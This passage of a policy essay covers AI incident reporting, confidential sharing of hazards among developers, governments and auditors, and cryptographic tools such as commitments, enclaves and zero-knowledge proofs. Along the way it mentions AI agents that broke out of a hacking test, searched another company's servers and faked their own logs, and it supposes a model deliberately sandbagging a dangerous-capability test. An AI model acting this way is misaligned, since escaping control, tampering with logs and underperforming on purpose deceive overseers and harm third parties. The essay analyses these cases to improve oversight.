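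AI probably needs both mandatory and voluntary incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses and minor incidents better, and that very broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. A regulator that received reports of every odd action by every agent would also struggle to find the important ones, and aviation relies on volunteers to report near misses. But pilots volunteer in return for protection from penalties, and there are thousands of them to report what they see. Only a few companies could have reported the behaviour OpenAI saw in May, and if one of them keeps quiet, the others learn nothing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, considers mandatory thresholds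 and voluntary channels together. Developers could report every control incident promptly, whether or not it caused harm, and send near misses in a regular batch.

### Candid reports as evidence in lawsuits

In its August account, OpenAI admits that staff saw warning signs in late May and that, in hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Other developers can learn a lot from this admission. But a lawyer suing OpenAI could also read it to a jury, because it suggests that the company had reason to foresee the danger and kept testing. Lawyers for the next developer that reports an incident may therefore advise it to describe what its model did and say as little as possible about what its managers knew.

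Confidential reporting only partly removes this fear. California's exemption stops journalists and competitors from requesting a report, but a court might still order the company to produce its copy. The report may also reach the attorney general, who can sue. Even if federal agencies limit regulatory liability, a victim such as Hugging Face could still claim damages. Arguably it should be able to, since it did nothing wrong and may need the developer's records to prove what happened. A law could instead keep the developer's analysis and recommendations out of damages trials while leaving the facts available, as US law does with the conclusions of air crash investigators.

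Fear of lawsuits could do more damage by discouraging companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it chose to search old transcripts, which neither California's law nor the federal practices required. A more cautious company might have decided it was safer not to know, particularly if the reporting period starts only at discovery. GovAI's proposal to specify which records developers must keep would help, but a law would also have to require someone to read them.

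## Sharing hazards in confidence with governments, auditors and competitors

A company that discloses a hazard often bears most of the harm from doing so, while others get most of the benefit. Suppose a developer discovers that its agents can break out of a common type of sandbox. (The numbers here are invented.) Publishing the discovery would do the developer 5 units of harm and 2 units of good, because outsiders would help it fix the sandbox. Everyone else would gain 20 units. The world as a whole would be 17 units better off, but the developer would be 3 units worse off, so it stays silent.

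The developer would disclose the hazard if the cost of disclosure fell below 2. In this example, the cost of 5 consists of 1 for what rivals would learn, 1 for bad publicity and 3 for lawsuits and penalties, and a safe harbour would halve the legal cost.

| How the developer discloses | Cost to the developer | Net result after saving 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Publishes everything | 5 | −3 |
| Publishes everything except trade secrets | 4 | −2 |
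| Reports in confidence | 3 | −1 |
| Reports in confidence under a safe harbour | 1.5 | +0.5 |

Protecting trade secrets achieves little here because the developer mainly fears lawsuits. If it mainly feared competitors, confidentiality alone might be enough.

A government can also fine developers for hiding hazards. If officials have a one-in-five chance of discovering a hidden hazard, the fine has to exceed 15 before the developer would rather publish than stay silent, but only 5 before it would rather report in confidence. Confidentiality can therefore make a mandatory reporting rule easier to enforce. But a confidential report saves others 20 only if the official who receives it passes it on to people who can act on it.

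### Developers telling their competitors

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards
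- threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a member may test its safeguards against a rival's collection of jailbreaks but may not use the collection to improve its products in other ways.

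The agreement can increase the benefits of disclosure as well as reduce its drawbacks, because a member that shares a flaw can hope to hear about other members' flaws. But a member could also listen and contribute little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols, but gave no numbers. An online forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the Forum would deal with a member that misused a secret. The commenter still sees promise in private channels, because a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers tell other developers things they would not let them publish.

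The agreement also leaves out most of the people a hazard could affect. Hugging Face is not a member, so a warning that reached only members would not have helped it. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

Antitrust law limits what competing developers can tell one another. US law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging commercial plans can help them reach such agreements. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is fairly safe, but telling it the release date or price of the next model is much riskier. The hardest case would be a finding so alarming that several developers wanted to delay their models together, since a joint delay might protect the public but would also reduce competition.

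The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' lawyers to define what members could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. More than a year later, its executive director was still asking for clear guidance on what developers may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Regulators could help by publishing examples of information sharing they would and would not challenge.

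Competitors can also test one another's products. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Because the models were already public, the exchange revealed few secrets but came too late to affect the decision to release them.

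### Government testers

Government testers can examine a model before its release. The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Both have tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to a *Guardian* report that Meserole cites.

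Under such agreements, testers may get early access to a model and technical help from the developer, which lets them find hazards ordinary users would miss. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, before publishing its account. The developer and the testers largely decide what the public learns. In April 2026, the British institute published its findings on the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

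American officials who leak trade secrets can face prosecution, and Exemption 4 probably covers most documents that a developer hands over voluntarily and normally keeps private. It is less certain that the exemption covers the government's own test results. An agency would have to argue that the results reveal information the developer supplied, as the FAA's comments on Boeing's documents did. Meserole also asked for clarity about when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer. Agencies could provide much of that clarity by stating in each agreement what they will publish.

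When access is voluntary, testers depend on the companies they test. A developer that dislikes a critical report can offer less access next time, which gives testers a reason to soften their public criticism. A legal right to test models would reduce this pressure.

### METR's check of Anthropic's redactions

An outside auditor can check a company's redactions without revealing the secrets they cover. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would carry out sabotage. METR received both the full text and a version with the planned redactions, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

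As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, the team assessed:

- what kinds of information Anthropic had removed
- whether its published reasons were sound
- whether it had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's
- whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had removed fairly little, mostly technical details of how it filtered data and trained its models, how the models differed from one another, and how its internal research was going. It said the cuts were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the passages fitted those reasons and that publishing them would plausibly help competitors. It judged that the benefit to transparency or safety would be "marginal or negative".

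METR did ask for more explanation in one place, where the redacted text included part of the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then disclosed in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts improvements in training methods), but it did not publish the estimate. Readers therefore knew what kind of evidence METR had seen.

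METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. But comparing two versions won't reveal a fact missing from both, so METR questioned Anthropic about evidence outside the report.

METR could not directly verify the computing estimates, and it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published its review. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic review the text before publication. METR reported that Anthropic changed nothing, and that both sides understood the purpose was to catch leaks, not to approve conclusions. METR did not say whether Anthropic had paid for the work.

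METR (2026) applied the same four criteria to Anthropic's report on a later model, Opus 4.6. Showing private evidence to outsiders has also become more common. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than it had in earlier reviews. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 was low. The arrangement will be tested harder when a redacted passage contains evidence that a model is dangerous and the developer still wants to release it.

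### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Even if an auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, a third party can still sue a company over what it shares. Congress reduced that risk for cybersecurity in 2015 by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or a security flaw, and measures to defend against them.

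If a company shares such information as the Act prescribes, nobody can sue it for doing so, and the U.S. Code exempts the exchange from antitrust law. A company that shares the information with the federal government keeps its trade secret protection, and agencies must withhold the information from public-records requests. Regulators can't use it to take action against the company's lawful activities, although they may use it to write cybersecurity rules.

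These protections cover the sharing of information but not the events it describes. If OpenAI had sent Hugging Face a warning under the Act, Hugging Face could not have sued over the warning but could still have sued over the break-in. In the invented example, most of the 3 for lawsuits and penalties would probably remain. The Act also applies only to threats to information systems. Developers could use it to share a method of hacking a model, but not a finding that the model helps people make a biological virus. The Act creates no duty to share information or warn anyone, which is explicit in the U.S. Code.

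The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again for several days early in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap measure then extended it to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. A company planning a sharing scheme to last several years can't rely much on legal protection that may expire within a week.

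Mandatory reports can also be exempt from public-records requests, as in California's AI law. Federal law exempts certain cyber incident reports from federal and state records requests and preserves trade secret protection for their contents, according to the text on CustomsMobile. A blanket exemption reassures companies because nobody has to argue about whether each fact is commercial, but it also hides facts that no competitor could use. A legislature could keep the full report confidential and still require the agency to publish a short description of the hazard.

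### Safe harbours for early reporting

Safe harbours reduce the legal liability a company can still face after reporting a hazard in confidence. A safe harbour for AI developers, modelled on aviation's, could lower fines for a company that reports soon after the first warning sign, preserves its records and fixes the problem. The company would lose the protection if it had hidden or ignored earlier warnings.

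The main argument against such a promise is that fear of penalties also makes companies careful. If a developer knew that reporting an escape would erase every consequence, it might spend less on its sandbox. This is a good reason to reduce fines for developers that report promptly, rather than waive the fines entirely, and to let victims claim compensation. But if victims' claims make up most of a developer's legal risk, lower fines won't persuade it to report, and the government will need to make reporting mandatory and penalize developers that fail to report.

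The Forum warns against designing a sharing scheme so that taking part triggers a duty to report to a regulator, because members would then share less. The concern is reasonable for early hints that may turn out to be nothing. But for a serious incident, the duty to report should depend on what happened, regardless of whether the developer has told its competitors. Otherwise, six companies could know about a danger unknown to the government.

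### Why removing names hides little

Removing names protects pilots because there are so many of them, but frontier developers have far fewer companies to hide among.

Suppose a regulator published a notice that an unnamed developer's agents had escaped a hacking test and searched another company's servers for the answers. If only the Forum's six members could have been responsible, a random guess would be right one time in six. If three of them were known to be testing suitable models that month, it would be right one time in three. Each innocent developer could also rule itself out, and the victim might have logs that identified the developer responsible.

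The regulator could remove more details, but readers would soon be unable to learn from what was left. For example, "An AI system behaved unexpectedly" doesn't identify anyone, but it is too vague to be useful. Combining incidents into annual totals has the same drawback when there are only a few incidents.

Anonymity would work better in a larger group. Many thousands of hospitals, banks and software companies use AI agents, and they could report near misses to a de-identified database like the one for pilots. The largest developers need protections that work even if readers guess who they are, such as limits on how regulators and courts may use a report.

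### The cryptography warning of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed this hazard in stages, telling the US government first and consulting it about "what to disclose and when", according to their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026).

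The government had issued the public warning three days earlier, urging a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. This is designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say it does not share these weaknesses. Both companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. They have not named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

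This differs from ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure because no single manufacturer can fix a weakness in the mathematics. Everyone who relies on the affected algorithms has to replace them, which could take years, so a 90-day deadline for publishing the method would make little sense.

The companies gave security, not competition, as the reason for their secrecy. A new method of breaking codes and evidence of what an unreleased model can do might also be valuable trade secrets, but Anthropic's earlier conduct supports the stated reason. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described two new attacks, including one on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic was evidently willing to show competitors what its model could do when publication put nobody at immediate risk. The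 December secrecy should therefore end once the vulnerable systems have been replaced, but the companies set no date for publishing more.

The warning gave people enough information to start moving to the new standards but not to decide what to replace first, and it was confusing. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The government and the companies could have avoided some of this by agreeing on one public description of the danger before anyone issued a warning.

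The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming the "private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. The National Security Agency also breaks foreign codes, so it could have an interest in keeping a weakness secret. That is less of a worry here because the agency has called for an immediate switch, which would make the weakness useless. Still, outsiders can't check how promptly the companies reported the discoveries or how long officials waited before warning anyone, because the dates are secret too.

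### Capture, payment and leaks

Regulators who work closely with a few companies may come to see problems as the companies do, or hope to work for them later. Critics call this regulatory capture, and confidentiality makes it harder to detect because nobody else can see the evidence the regulator accepted. It would help if a second reader with different incentives, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, had access to the same files.

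Auditors have a more direct conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. Even if the payment can't depend on the findings, as in Illinois, an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. The state could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself, but it would then need enough expertise to choose good ones.

Every additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. Illinois's limits on copying and note-taking help prevent the theft of files but make careful checking harder. Rules on how readers may use what they learn give even less protection. An engineer who learns a rival's new way of testing a model can't forget it when working on a product, and the rival would struggle to prove that the engineer had used it.

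The most serious objection to confidential sharing is that it may replace public disclosure instead of leading to it. A developer can tell a regulator, an auditor and five competitors about a hazard without telling its customers. Any law that protects confidential reports should therefore set a deadline for telling the public, perhaps when the developer has fixed the hazard or after 90 days, whichever comes first. A developer that needs longer should have to explain why to someone with the power to refuse the extension.

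## Proving a safety claim without revealing the secret behind it

Anyone who receives a secret in confidence can leak it, but cryptography lets a developer back up a safety claim without sharing the secret. A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment today with almost no effort or expense. Secure enclaves have worked in trials, including one with a secret commercial model, but zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow or too limited for most safety tests.

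### Commitments

A commitment fixes the contents of a document without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to create two files that produce the same string.

Suppose a developer's private test report, m, contains the sentence "The filter failed in 17 of 100 attacks." The developer picks a long random number, r, and publishes only

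c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two together. Say that c begins with 8b1f (an invented value). A year later, the developer gives an investigator m and r. The investigator hashes them and gets the same c, so this must be the report the developer had a year ago. If someone had changed 17 to 7, the result would be completely different.

The random number, r, stops outsiders from working out the hidden words by guessing. This matters for redacted reports because readers already know every other word. Without r, a rival could fill the gap with each number from 0 to 100, hash the 101 versions and see which one matched. If r is 256 bits long, the rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values of r for each version.

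A developer can also commit to a report in pieces, then reveal one section and keep the rest secret. With four sections, it hashes each one with its own random number to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then calculates

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄) and c = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

and publishes c. To reveal the third section, it hands over that section, its random number, h₄ and h₁₂. Anyone can then recalculate c without learning what the other sections contain. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, uses the same structure to commit to the intermediate steps of a model's calculations.

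The state AI laws require developers to keep unredacted information for five years, but an official who later reads it may not be able to tell whether somebody has edited it. If the developer had published a commitment to the full text with the redacted version, the official could check in seconds.

But a commitment can't show that the report was true or complete. A dishonest developer could commit to two versions and later reveal the more flattering one, so each report should have only one commitment, in a dated public record. It could also refuse to reveal the report or claim to have lost r, unless the law requires it to keep both and hand them over.

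### Secure enclaves

An outside evaluator's test questions are often secret too. If the evaluator sends them to the developer's service, they may end up in the training data for the next model. If the developer sends the evaluator the model's weights instead, the evaluator could leak them.

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer where the two can meet. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also uses built-in secret keys from its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software it is running. This signed hash, called an attestation, lets outsiders check that the enclave is running the program they agreed to.

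Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a test works:

1. One side rents an enclave, and both check its attestation.
2. If necessary, each side gives the other a mock model or mock questions so that they can write compatible code.
3. Each side uploads its secrets and its code, and both approve the code.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should get it.

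Either side can hide parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for coordinating these steps, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the test. Because the trial used no real secrets, it couldn't show whether either organisation would trust an enclave with one.

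In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran three standard benchmarks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compressed to fit into the enclave. Their design records the score in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave too, users can check that it is the one the auditor tested.

Their enclave ran on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors without one and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining gap came from not using a GPU. Newer GPUs can run enclaves, and Trask, Messing and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that doing so slows the work by less than 5 per cent, but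 they give no measurement of their own.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first test of this kind on a secret commercial model. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private test. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights and Google never saw the questions or the answers. The test showed that the arrangement works, but the technical paper gives no scores, so the public did not learn how safe the model is.

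An enclave protects secrets only if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Some of the code was also closed to inspection because rewriting it with open components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted it. That is reasonable for a first trial, but a regulator that distrusts a developer should insist on another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

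Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on several makes of enclave would make the result more trustworthy, since anyone faking it would have to break all of them. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this would put the secrets at greater risk, because breaking just one enclave would be enough to leak them.

The August trial used a single GPU, but the largest models need many, and traffic between GPUs could reveal something about the model. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigation. An expert who sees a strange answer usually wants to try something else, but in this design the developer must first approve any new code.

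### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Whoever checks the proof has to trust only the mathematics and the checking software, not a chip manufacturer or a cloud company.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test scores. The developer turns the model's calculations into a long list of equations and publishes H(W), a hash of the weights. It then runs the model on N questions. For each question xᵢ, it proves that a model with this hash gave the answer f(xᵢ). Finally it combines these proofs into one, Π, and publishes Π with the model's average error,

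(1/N) Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

where yᵢ is the correct answer. Readers can check the score without seeing the weights, or even the individual answers, which a rival could use to train a copy. They can still infer the model's general architecture.

This was far too slow for real use in 2024. The language model in the experiment had only 250,000 parameters, and proving one step of its output took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. Proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions one after another would have taken 32 days.

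Proofs have become much faster since. Later in 2024, a system called zkLLM handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues introduced *zkGPT*, which proved GPT-2's output in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with about 400 billion parameters. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg compares FlashProve with another new system, Sable, which proves longer passages from smaller models.

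| System | Largest language model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one step | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

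At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions in about two and a half hours, if each question fit within 1,024 tokens. That is fast enough for an annual safety test but too slow to use on every customer's question because, according to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system needs to read the same text.

Sable is cheap, at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, but it doesn't protect trade secrets. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

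Other researchers save time by checking only random samples of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while the sampling method took milliseconds. However, the sampling method's proofs reveal some of the weights. Song's system is designed to hide the weights, but with its default settings a company could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the words, and still pass the check.

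FlashProve and Sable also apply their proofs to a modified copy of the model, not the version a user normally gets. The copy calculates in whole numbers because the rounded decimals that models usually use can give different results on different machines. FlashProve's copy chose a different next token from the original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Such differences may hardly change the total score on a long test, and two of Sable's copies stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The differences matter more if the safety claim is that a model almost never does something dangerous.

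Many safety tests don't fit entirely into a proof. In a test of whether a model helps novices plan a virus, a proof could cover what the model wrote, but not whether the novices were really novices or how strictly the biologists graded their plans. A hacking test can run for hours and involve far more than the 16,384 tokens that Sable has handled.

### What a valid proof leaves open

None of these tools shows that the developer chose the right test. South and colleagues concede that a proof of a score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, a proof will correctly confirm the misleadingly low score.

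The developer can also choose which results to prove. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a case in which a leading company privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best. It can help to require the developer to publish a commitment to the model, the questions and the pass mark before the test, and later account for every commitment it made. But a developer could still try the test privately before committing.

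A score also doesn't show which model customers are using. To show that, the developer would have to serve the model from an enclave or prove that some live answers came from the tested model. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge suspicious answers, so that the developer has to produce proofs only for those. This wouldn't cover a model that the company uses only internally, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

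Incident records have a similar problem. If a developer commits to its activity logs every hour, nobody can rewrite them undetected after an accident. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked parts of their own logs, and a commitment to a faked log would only prove that nobody had changed it since. The agents must be unable to tamper with the logging system, and someone still has to notice the incident and report it.

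### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

All of these tools depend on cryptography, and it isn't publicly known whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect them. The companies did not mention hash functions, enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs in their joint statement.

The companies recommend post-quantum cryptography, which mainly replaces today's public-key encryption and digital signatures, so the weaknesses may well be there. They also say the US post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of those standards builds signatures out of hash functions. This is mildly reassuring for commitments, and for FlashProve and Sable, which rely on hashes. But it is not conclusive, because a commitment requires a hash function for which finding two files with the same hash is infeasible, and that standard does not.

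Enclaves and older zero-knowledge systems look more exposed. Enclaves generally use conventional signatures for attestations and conventional encryption for uploads. South and colleagues' system and zkLLM rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace. Someone who broke the relevant algorithms could forge an attestation or a proof of a false score.

Developers could repair some of this damage. If they had kept the model, they could repeat a test with newer cryptography. They could also protect an old commitment by committing to the same report again with a stronger hash function before anyone broke the first one. But they could not restore a trade secret once it had leaked, for example if someone had recorded the encrypted upload of a model's weights to an enclave and later broke the encryption.
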